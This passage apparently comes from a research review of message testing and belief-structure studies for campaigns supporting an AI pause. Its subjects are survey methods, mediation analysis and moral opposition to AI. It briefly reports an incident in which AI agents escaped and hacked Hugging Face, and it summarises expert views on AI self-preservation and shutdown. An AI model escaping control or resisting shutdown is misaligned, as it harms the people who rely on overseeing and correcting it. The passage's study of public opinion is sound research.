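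Those parents may have been consistent, since a parent can prefer a rule that keeps AI from all children and still not want their own child to be the only one without it. Demis Hassabis similarly made his support for a pause conditional on others pausing too. Researchers who measured only whether a warning made people use AI less could therefore miss an increase in support for a pause.

Of these experiments, only Roniger's asked specifically about a pause, and it was the six-month pause debated in 2023. If support for a longer halt responds to messages the way support for regulation does, a single article might move it by about 3% of the scale. Her results are a reason to doubt that the two respond alike, since the fear article did best on the pause, while the hope article did at least as well as the fear article on regulation.

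## Message tests run by campaigns and communication organisations

Campaigns also run their own message tests, usually by asking people which messages they find convincing. In 2023, Nik Samoylov's Campaign for AI Safety, which called for a moratorium on more capable AI, used surveys to test billboards and narratives. In *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, an email from around June that year, Samoylov recalled that the phrase "God-like AI" had not resonated well, especially with older people. The campaign then tested alternatives.

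A result like that can help a campaign avoid an irritating phrase. But someone can find "God-like AI" blasphemous or silly and still want a moratorium, so the phrase may not have lost the campaign any support. Larger tests since then raise the same question of whether a message that people rate highly also increases support for a pause.

### Eighteen messages in competition

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

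Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times displayed

The test used MaxDiff, which makes people choose between messages. This has an advantage over asking them to rate each message separately, because people often give everything a high rating. Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly.

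The computer randomised which messages appeared together, but didn't divide people into groups that saw different messages. Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 came up three or four times on average. Almost everyone saw any given message at least once, so there was no control group. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report asking about a pause, or measuring attitudes before and after people saw the messages. The scores therefore measure which messages people preferred, or thought would move them, not whether the messages changed their views.

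The scores are also relative, because every question produces one winner and one loser. They don't measure how much, if at all, the messages increased support for a pause, since one theme would have come first even if none of the 18 messages had any effect.

People can rate a message highly without being persuaded by it. AI Impacts tested an argument about music that people rated highly but that did poorly at raising their estimates of the danger. Similarly, the jobs theme won a test of what would make people act, but it may not lead them to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

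Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down the average. In the mental health theme, a first-person message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real had this effect. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. The messages on existential risk might also have been weak examples of their theme, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

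The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' web summary of the paper, makes the same claim. In the detailed results, however, existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which is relevant to campaigns on university campuses.

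### Two receptive audiences

Trippenbach and colleagues also identify two groups as especially receptive to messages about everyday harms, using a different survey. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales, each between two opposite statements, and an algorithm sorted them into 20 segments by their answers. The researchers picked out five segments whose members were more worried about AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action. They then concentrated on two of these.

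The first group, Tech-Positive Urbanites, tend to be highly educated and politically active. They use AI a lot but fear for their own jobs. The second group, World Guardians, are a little older and better off. They vote and sign petitions, and they worry more about society than about their own work. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

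The researchers don't report how either group responded to the 18 messages, so "receptive" is a prediction based on what these people already believe and do. Choosing groups this way is sensible for finding volunteers but less useful for finding people to persuade, since most World Guardians already want more regulation.

### Turning a dial

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages win them over and which put them off. Engagious used this method on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026. It recommends a script in four steps:

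1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI itself threatening humans.
4. Government policies to deal with them.

Before the first round, Engagious expected that a script should start with present harms and use the credibility gained there to introduce the risk of catastrophe. It hadn't expected that the script would also need a real incident between the two. Once the Hugging Face story had replaced the warnings from AI company heads, participants no longer dismissed the future problems as fearmongering. Engagious credits the story with "a sizable persuasive effect".

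The story may explain the improvement, but the August script had changed in other ways too. It included the new argument about dehumanisation and admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Engagious thought these films and shows gave people a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry instead that Hollywood's killer robots make the danger look like something from a superhero film. The dial tests can't show whether the reference to science fiction helped, because no group heard the August script without it.

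Engagious also does not report testing the same passages in a different order. Starting with present harms may well be best, but finding out would require playing the part about catastrophe first to a random half of the participants. Its summary gives no scores or numbers of participants. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them hear one another's opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people answering separately.

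Participants supported all six policies in the script:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The six policies did not include a pause. In the first round, participants backed the policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Engagious considers this an important finding, and it is important for a campaign that wants those policies. It also means that the Hugging Face story had little room to increase support for them, since people already agreed. *UK Compass*, which combined focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults with real-time testing of five policy messages, likewise found that respondents in Britain had already formed strong and largely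 protective views on AI.

A pause is harder than a kill switch to justify by present harms alone, so the argument about catastrophe may matter more for it. Some of the participants' reservations also apply to a pause. Conservatives preferred specific policies to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A script asking for an international pause might therefore persuade more of them than one asking for an American pause, but Engagious would have to test that.

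Participants also heard an optimistic script from the other side, and it did badly. They didn't believe that AI would bring longer lives, more food and a booming economy, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

### Values and metaphors

The FrameWorks Institute ran three randomised online survey experiments with control groups. Of the 8,255 people in its research, 7,867 took part in these experiments, and the rest in interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey. The institute published the findings in 2026 but says it ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so most participants had little experience of chatbots.

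Its goal was to get people to see AI as a question of social justice. It tested several kinds of frame:

| Kind of frame | Examples |
|---|---|
| Explanations | AI finds patterns in data; humans are involved at every stage; biased data produce biased results |
| Metaphors | AI echoes, amplifies or shreds; AI mines data |
| Values | Fairness, rights, justice |
| Issues | A system rigged by the rich or by corporations; control over personal data |

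The FrameWorks Institute recommends appealing to the value of justice, using the metaphors "echo" and "amplify", and focusing on the issues of social power and social justice. The following experimental effects support some of these choices.

| Text | Belief | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
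| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

The echo metaphor had little effect unless the text connected it to power. The last effect in the table was only marginal by the FrameWorks Institute's own standard. The institute compared 32 texts with control groups. If it checked each text against five sets of questions, about eight of the 160 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no text had any effect. The best-scoring texts are probably also less effective than they look, because the highest scores tend to be partly due to luck (the winner's curse).

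The outcomes in the table closely match the content of the texts. In other experiments on AI, most of the outcomes that changed most also matched the texts. This was also true of the justice text, which warned that AI harms Black, Brown and low-income communities and improved people's understanding that biased AI does so.

The experiments also asked about policies, such as independent audits of the data used to train AI. The FrameWorks Institute published no effects of any value, metaphor or issue frame on support for these policies. In interviews, the amplification metaphor and the frame about social power led some people to suggest regulation themselves, but the interviews had no control group.

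The texts may have changed policy support too little for the experiments to detect. Each group had about 225 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is about 5 points on the institute's 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. Other experiments on AI have typically changed support for regulation by about 3% of the scale, and the experiments described here would usually have missed an effect of that size.

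The first experiment included a question about a measure close to a pause. The FrameWorks Institute asked 1,557 people how much they would support "halting the use and development of AI for existing companies" until an independent ethical assessment was complete and all concerns had been addressed. This goes further than most proposed pauses because it would also halt the use of existing systems. The institute has not published separate results for this question. Those results could show whether any of the first six texts, which defined AI or described how it handles biased data, made people more willing to halt it.

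### Calming the fear of a takeover

One FrameWorks Institute recommendation could work against a pause. The institute advises communicators to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day take over seemed reassured by this explanation. The institute considers that a success because it wants to move the conversation from "unrealized dystopian concerns" to present injustice. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit from August, turns the institute's research into guidance for advocates and campaigners.

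If the definition does calm fears of a takeover, it removes one of the main reasons for a pause. The argument behind the reassurance is also weak, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

The evidence that the definition calms people is also limited. In the pilot survey, 250 people answered questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the questions again. Average answers improved, but every group read a definition, so there was no control group to show whether reading one caused the improvement. Only 21% of participants thought that their understanding of AI had changed. Still, the case illustrates why a campaign can't simply borrow another organisation's winning message, since a text can do what the FrameWorks Institute wants and still reduce support for a pause.

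### Everyday harms or extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns should lead with everyday harms because the public already favours regulating AI but doesn't care about it enough to make politicians act. They think talk of extinction can't fix this because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. In their view, messages about everyday harms, such as those to jobs and children, avoid these problems.

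They also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after prominent warnings from experts, but searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This suggests that the suicide stories got people's attention, but many people search for whatever is in the news. The researchers acknowledge that search data don't reliably predict lasting mobilisation, and that nobody has directly tested their psychological explanation on messages about AI.

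However, their figures show that fear of losing control of AI is about as common as the fears they recommend using, although people may feel it less strongly. They report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control. In their own survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

They also consider an awkward precedent, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced opinion and policy even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so the danger was not abstract to them. If this explanation is right, an actual AI incident could make warnings about catastrophe more persuasive. The Hugging Face attack was much smaller than the bombing of a city, but Engagious's participants took catastrophe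 more seriously after hearing about it. The MaxDiff test took place nine months before the attack, so existential risk might score better now.

Even if everyday harms are the best way to get attention, people drawn in by them may support policies other than a pause. A parent who worries about chatbots may want age limits, and a worker who fears losing a job may want retraining or a tax on automation. None of these requires a halt to building more powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a campaign could stall at shallow measures such as age restrictions. They hope that campaigners can use public anger about particular harms to win safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and transparency, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda, but they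 offer the comparison as a way to think about the problem rather than a forecast.

That kind of success might both help and hurt a pause campaign. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a conditional pause lost most of its support when the alternative was mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation. A campaign that convinces people that testing and audits will solve the problem may therefore win good laws but reduce support for a pause. This would be a problem for anyone who thinks that only a pause would prevent extinction, though not for those who think such laws would be enough.

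Some everyday harms are better arguments for a pause than others. Many harms to children come from products already on sale, which most proposals for a pause would not affect. Job losses are a better argument, because more powerful systems could replace more workers and a pause would delay that. A message could say: "They are building machines to do your job. Stop them until we have agreed what happens to you." This would combine the most popular theme in the MaxDiff test with a call for a pause, but it would also attract people who want the pause to end once workers have a deal.

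Campaigns may not have to choose one theme. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction made people care less about immediate harms, and Engagious's script uses both. But the script could still lead people to favour the policies that address the complaints it opens with.

For about $12,000, a campaign could test whether messages about jobs raise support for a pause. It would randomly assign people to read messages about jobs, messages about existential risk or an unrelated text, and then ask everyone whether they support a pause, mandatory safety standards and help for displaced workers. With about 1,570 people in each group, it could reliably detect a 5-percentage-point difference in support for any of these policies. If the jobs messages raised support for helping workers but not for a pause, the campaign would know that those messages were building support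 for a different cause.

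## Studies of how beliefs about AI fit together

A message can change the belief it targets without changing support for a policy. Brodeur and colleagues' negative texts, for instance, moved beliefs about AI and the environment more than five times as far as they moved support for regulating AI companies. Perhaps most people connect the two only loosely. Belief structure is the pattern of such connections. A campaign that knew which beliefs go with support for a pause could avoid spending money on messages about the others.

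Health campaigners have a simple way of estimating what a belief is worth. Hornik, Volinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the Hornik & Woolf approach to choosing media campaign themes*, examined 16 beliefs about smoking among 3,204 Americans aged 13 to 25. For each belief, they calculated what a perfectly successful campaign could achieve:

potential gain = share of non-smokers among people who strongly hold the belief − share of non-smokers among everyone

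Among respondents who strongly agreed that daily smoking would control them, 96.2% hadn't smoked in the past month, compared with 92.3% of all respondents. If a campaign made everyone strongly agree, and they then behaved like those who already did, the share of non-smokers would rise by 3.9 points. The same calculation gives a potential gain of 0.04 points for the belief that tobacco companies had deliberately made cigarettes more addictive. About two-thirds of respondents did not strongly agree with this, so a campaign could have persuaded many people, but those who did strongly agree were hardly less likely to smoke. Arguments about the misconduct of AI companies might have the same weakness, though that would need its own study.

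A campaign also has to target a belief it can change. *Perceived behavioral control as a potential precursor of walking* warns against targeting beliefs that are true or that come from direct experience. Someone who sees a chatbot make silly mistakes every day may be hard to convince that AI is powerful.

### From people's reasons to a questionnaire

Researchers should begin by asking people for their reasons, since the public may not think about AI in the terms that researchers do. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about a Center for AI Safety statement, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

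| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm, for example because it isn't sentient | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement's wording probably prompted some of the answers about priorities, because many people objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. People who objected to that comparison might still support a pause. Younger objectors mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%), and climate change came up often. Rethink Priorities found the age difference while exploring the data, so it needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

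People may also invent reasons after the fact, or leave out the one that matters most. Only 8.8% of objectors mentioned human control, but many of the others may have taken it for granted. The explanations are therefore more useful for suggesting questions than for measuring how common each belief is. A study of support for a pause would also need reasons from people who favour one and people who are undecided. *Development of theory-based health messages* adds a step in which researchers, once they know which beliefs predict the outcome, ask people why they hold those beliefs and use the answers as material for the messages.

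The next step is to turn each reason into a statement that people can agree or disagree with. Each statement should express a single belief. "AI is powerful and nobody can control it" contains two, and someone who accepts only one has no good answer. Researchers should also leave out statements that restate the policy. Agreement with "AI companies should slow down" would correlate strongly with support for a pause, but a campaign would learn nothing from that.

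Careless measurement can hide a link. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same people again a week or two later, or by asking several similar questions and checking how well the answers agree. A common measure of that agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the answers agree closely. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Their four questions about the risks of AI had an alpha of 0.88, but their three about trust in government had an alpha of only 0.64. Noise weakens correlations:

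observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two beliefs truly correlate at 0.5, and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.3.

After estimating the links, researchers should test them on people whose answers they haven't used yet. Twenty beliefs form 190 pairs, and about ten of those pairs would appear linked at the 5% level even if none were. Hornik and colleagues ran a harder test by interviewing their respondents again six months later. Beliefs with a larger potential gain tended to better predict who would be a non-smoker by then, with a correlation of 0.53 across the 16 beliefs. Potential gain was still only a rough guide, though a useful one. The belief with the largest potential gain, that smoking causes sexual or fertility problems, didn't significantly predict later behaviour.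 The expectation that close friends would disapprove had almost the same potential gain and was the best predictor.

### Three models of the same answers

A factor model explains many answers by one hidden attitude. In its simplest form, each answer is

answer = loading × hidden attitude + everything else

An answer's loading measures how closely it follows the underlying attitude. If answers about job losses and extinction have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a general dislike of AI, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even though neither belief influences the other. A message that weakened one belief then wouldn't change the other, unless it also changed the underlying dislike. One factor of this kind seems to underlie moral opposition to different uses of AI. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, however, a single factor accounted for only 37% of the variation across the main measures of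 risk, trust and policy support.

In a network of partial correlations, researchers draw a line between two beliefs if the beliefs are still correlated among people who give the same answers to all the other questions. The network doesn't include a hidden attitude that underlies the beliefs. The lines have no direction, so they don't show which belief influences the other.

A Bayesian network replaces the lines with arrows. Each belief has a table of probabilities that depends only on the beliefs with arrows pointing to it. For a chain from belief in AI's power, through belief that nobody can control it, to support for a pause, the probability of any combination of answers is

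P(power, no control, pause) = P(power) × P(no control | power) × P(pause | no control)

Researchers can then enter one answer and calculate how likely the others become. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the model can't represent two beliefs that reinforce each other. An arrow doesn't necessarily mean that one belief causes another.

### One set of correlations, three causal stories

Suppose a survey finds that belief in powerful AI correlates at 0.5 with the belief that nobody can control it, and that the belief about control correlates at 0.5 with support for a pause. Belief in powerful AI correlates at 0.25 with support for a pause. The partial correlation between power and support, holding the belief about control constant, is

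(0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0 / 0.75 = 0

Among people with the same view about control, those who think AI is powerful are no more likely than others to support a pause. A network of partial correlations would therefore link views about power to views about control, and views about control to support for a pause, but would not link views about power directly to support.

At least three causal explanations fit these numbers exactly. People may conclude that powerful AI would be uncontrollable and therefore want a pause. Or they may already want a pause, perhaps because they dislike technology companies, and come to believe whatever justifies it. Or they may first believe that AI would be uncontrollable, which leads them both to want a pause and to think of AI as powerful. These explanations have very different implications for a campaign, so the table shows what would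 happen under each if a message raised one belief by one standard deviation and had no other direct effect.

| Causal story | Message that AI is powerful | Message that nobody can control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power → no control → support | No control +0.5, support +0.25 | Power 0, support +0.5 |
| Support → no control → power | No control 0, support 0 | Power +0.5, support 0 |
| No control → power, and no control → support | No control 0, support 0 | Power +0.5, support +0.5 |

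No amount of survey data of the same kind would distinguish these stories, and neither would an algorithm that draws arrows. An algorithm could reject a different story, in which power and support each influence the belief about control but are unrelated to each other, because power and support would then be uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.25.

Even without a direct line between power and support, a message about power still works, though less strongly, if people reason from power to control to a pause. *Evidence-Based Identification of Key Beliefs Explaining Adult Male Circumcision Motivation in Zimbabwe* makes the same point about beliefs that drop out of a statistical model because they overlap with others. Those beliefs may be the better targets if they are easier to change.

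Measurement error can also create a line that shouldn't be there. If the survey measured the belief about control with a reliability of 0.6 and the other two perfectly, control's correlations of 0.5 with the other two would shrink to about 0.39. The partial correlation between power and support would then be about 0.12 instead of zero.

### Support for slowing, banning and regulating AI

Perceived risk is strongly correlated with support for drastic limits on AI. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, the correlation was 0.60 for slowing AI development and 0.64 for banning advanced AI. After the researchers adjusted for trust and demographics, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were still 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing down and 0.59 more supportive of bans.

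The risk score averages answers about extinction with answers about harm to oneself, to Americans and to future generations, so it can't show whether fear of extinction matters more than fear of smaller harms. The score for bans averages support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, the largest data centres and sentient AI, though someone could support the last of these out of concern for the AI itself. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023 and 69% supported banning sentient AI.

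The survey also contains a real example of a misleading simple correlation. Bullock and colleagues' score for trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing down (−0.05). But people who scored high on it also tended to trust AI companies (0.50), and people who trusted the companies tended to oppose a slowdown (−0.41). Calculating the partial correlation from these figures gives about +0.20, so among people who trust the companies equally, those who trust government more are somewhat more supportive of slowing down.

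Two of the three questions used to measure "faith in government" were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the same calculation uses only the question about trusting governments, the result is zero. This suggests that believing governments *can* regulate AI matters more than trusting them in general. A campaign might do better to give examples of governments successfully restraining an industry than to praise officials, but the survey can't show that such examples would change anyone's mind.

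The fullest study of how beliefs about AI regulation fit together is *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which built a Bayesian network from a German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023. An algorithm searched for the arrows between variables that best fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 random resamplings of the data to see which arrows were stable. They also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those from beliefs about AI to age, education or voting intention. That is right for age, but it means the network could not have shown worry about AI changing how people vote.

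The main outcome was whether people thought there should be legal requirements for AI, and 90% did. Three variables had arrows pointing directly to it: opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules, voting intention, and having recently come across AI in the media. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought them too strict. It was 94% among left-wing voters and 88% among right-wing voters.

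Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was linked only indirectly to support for legal requirements, mainly through opinions of the EU's rules. Of those who strongly shared the fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected it. Combining the published probabilities for these links gives about 91% support for legal requirements among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful. The gap is small because almost everyone wanted some legal requirements. Fear could make a much bigger difference to support for a pause, which divides people far more, but the survey didn't include a question about one.

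Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU's rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements. However, applying their formula to their published probabilities gives only about 4.5%. The 32.9% figure may be a share of the variation that the network can predict rather than of all the variation in people's answers.

They also conclude that citizens critically assess whether existing efforts go far enough. But 92% of respondents gave an opinion on how strict the EU's rules were, though only 23% had heard of them. Many must have been expressing a general feeling about whether AI needs restraining, and people who feel it does would naturally want legal requirements.

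The results of a network analysis can depend on which questions it includes. Cremaschi and colleagues built a second network for people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, and replaced the general questions about AI with the specific risks people had named. Age had hardly mattered to opinions of the EU's rules in the full network, but it was the dominant factor in the second. The researchers think this happened because they had removed the question about uncontrollable AI, though differences between the people in the two networks could also be part of the reason.

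### Why AI experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements. He used an AI model to extract common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers, and turned them into nine statements. The 111 experts who responded tended towards one of two clusters of beliefs. The first is the view that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

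Some of these beliefs correlated with how soon the experts wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who never wanted it averaged 1.8, though they were only about 7% of the sample. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about had almost no correlation (0.09) with how soon people wanted it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but the result is a reason to test arguments about control before arguments about how near AGI is.

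Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to the detailed results, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

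Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with that belief, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. It was almost unrelated (0.09) to agreement that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety, and they both knew the ideas and took the risk seriously. Their answers could produce much of the correlation even if nobody had changed their mind after learning a concept.

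Field's randomised readings had no clear effect on these beliefs, but only 87 people reached that stage, and they were split among four texts. A better test of his explanation would randomly assign a few hundred sceptical experts to a clear lesson on either instrumental convergence or an unrelated topic. Researchers would check that the experts had understood the lesson, then ask for their views on control, catastrophe and when to build AGI.

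### Changing one belief and measuring the rest

The same approach works for the public. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either a text arguing that nobody may be able to turn off an advanced AI system or an unrelated text. Both groups would then answer questions about every belief in the network and about a pause, in random order so that no belief always comes just before the policy. If the text changes the belief about control, researchers can see from the other answers whether the change spreads. In the imaginary survey above, this one text would be enough to distinguish the three causal stories.

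There is some evidence that a change in one belief spreads to others. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) cites research by Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt in which interventions on one belief also affected beliefs they hadn't targeted. It is less clear which belief a campaign should target to start the largest spread. *Theoretical Note* (2025), which models persuasion mathematically as a disturbance to a network of beliefs, leaves that question open, along with what happens when some of the beliefs aren't measured.

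Messages can change beliefs they don't target, which can also make predictions from a survey wrong. Lee, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Validity of an Empirical Approach for Selecting Promising Message Topics*, compared messages about beliefs that were strongly linked to people's intentions with messages about weakly linked ones. All the messages raised intentions, although the researchers had expected the first kind to be more persuasive. The messages about weakly linked beliefs appeared to work by changing strongly linked beliefs that they hadn't targeted. A survey can therefore suggest which messages to test first, but it's a poor reason to reject a message without testing it.

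Lee and colleagues based that explanation on mediation analysis, the method Roniger used to study fear. Applied to a belief, its simplest version is:

indirect effect = effect of the message on the belief × effect of the belief on support

direct effect = total effect of the message on support − indirect effect

Suppose a text raises the belief that AI is uncontrollable by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of that belief raises support for a pause by 0.5. The indirect effect is then 0.1 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points if half the public supports a pause. Random assignment justifies the estimates of the text's effect on the belief and of its total effect on support. It does not justify the 0.5, because nobody randomly assigned the belief itself. That figure is right only if several assumptions hold:

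- Nothing unmeasured, such as a long-standing distrust of technology companies, affects both the belief and support for a pause.
- The text doesn't change something else, such as anger, that in turn affects both.
- The belief affects support, rather than support affecting the belief.
- The belief has the same effect on support whether or not people have read the text.
- The questions measure the belief accurately.

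A mediation analysis can attribute a text's whole effect to a belief that has no effect on support. Suppose the belief correlates with support at 0.5 only because people who distrust technology companies tend to hold the belief and to support a pause. The text raises the belief by 0.2 standard deviations, but it also makes people angry at the companies, and the anger raises support by 0.1. The analysis would multiply 0.2 by 0.5 and credit the belief with the whole increase. A campaign that trusted this result would write calmer, more technical texts about control and lose the anger that had raised support.

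In a stronger design, researchers also try to change the belief in the opposite direction. Half the people in each group would read a second text saying that engineers have found a reliable way to turn off advanced systems, and researchers would have to tell them afterwards that this was fictional. This reassurance should cancel most of the original text's effect on support if that text works by making AI seem uncontrollable, but not if it works by making people angry. Interpreting the results this way still requires assuming that the reassurance changes only the belief about control, though the other questions can reveal some of the reassurance's other effects.

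If the original text raises support by 5 points on its own and by 1 point alongside the reassurance, such a test needs about 4,900 people in each of its four groups to detect that 4-point difference with 80% power. At $2.50 per participant, that would cost $49,000 in total. A campaign that only wants to know whether its text works doesn't need this test. The expense makes sense for a campaign that plans to write many more texts and needs to know which belief those texts should address.

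## Evidence on moral appeals

Most of the beliefs in those studies are about facts, such as whether people can turn off an advanced AI system. Some people also object to AI because they think it is morally wrong. Psychologists call this attitude a moral conviction, as distinct from a preference or a judgement about harms and benefits. Before making a moral appeal for a pause, a campaign would want to know how many people already see AI in moral terms, and whether moral arguments persuade the others.

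Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports an early 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans in which 36% rated AI as more immoral than moral, 25% rated it as more moral, and 39% chose the midpoint. Only 8% called it extremely immoral. The midpoint is hard to interpret because people could choose it if they think AI does equal amounts of good and harm, or if they think a technology can't be moral or immoral. The question also can't distinguish moral conviction from mild dislike, because it offered only moral terms for expressing either.

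### Opposition that proof of safety wouldn't change

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues looked for stronger signs of conviction, beginning with American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They found moral language about AI at levels comparable to genetically modified food and vaccines, which some people have opposed on moral grounds for decades. A summary by Inzlicht, reposted on Marginal Revolution as *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), puts the number of headlines at 69,890 and ranks AI above both. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This is evidence about journalism more than about public opinion, since a journalist can accuse an AI company of wrongdoing in a headline without anyone objecting to AI itself.

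The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed *consequence insensitivity*, meaning they said they would still oppose the use even if it proved safe and beneficial. They also tended to think that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere, regardless of local opinion.

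"Most" could mean anything above half, so these absolute opponents may make up as little as 3% of the public for the least opposed use, and make up at least 22% for the most opposed. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, apparently chatbots.

The answers may overstate how fixed these views are. Some people may have said nothing would change their mind just to express strong opposition, a problem familiar from Graham and Coppock's work. Others may not accept the supposition. Someone who is certain that AI companions harm lonely people may be unable to imagine "even if it proved beneficial" and answer as if the harm remained.

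People who opposed one use of AI also tended to oppose the others, and a single underlying factor best described this pattern. Those with moral objections typically gave practical reasons for them. Inzlicht concludes that someone who offers three weak reasons to oppose AI is probably feeling rather than thinking. But a person can have both moral and practical objections, and may mention the practical one because they expect a stranger to take it more seriously. The single factor could also partly reflect distrust of the companies that make all these products. Inzlicht calls AI a "normal technology" when introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), and anyone who thinks so has more reason to find fierce opposition irrational.

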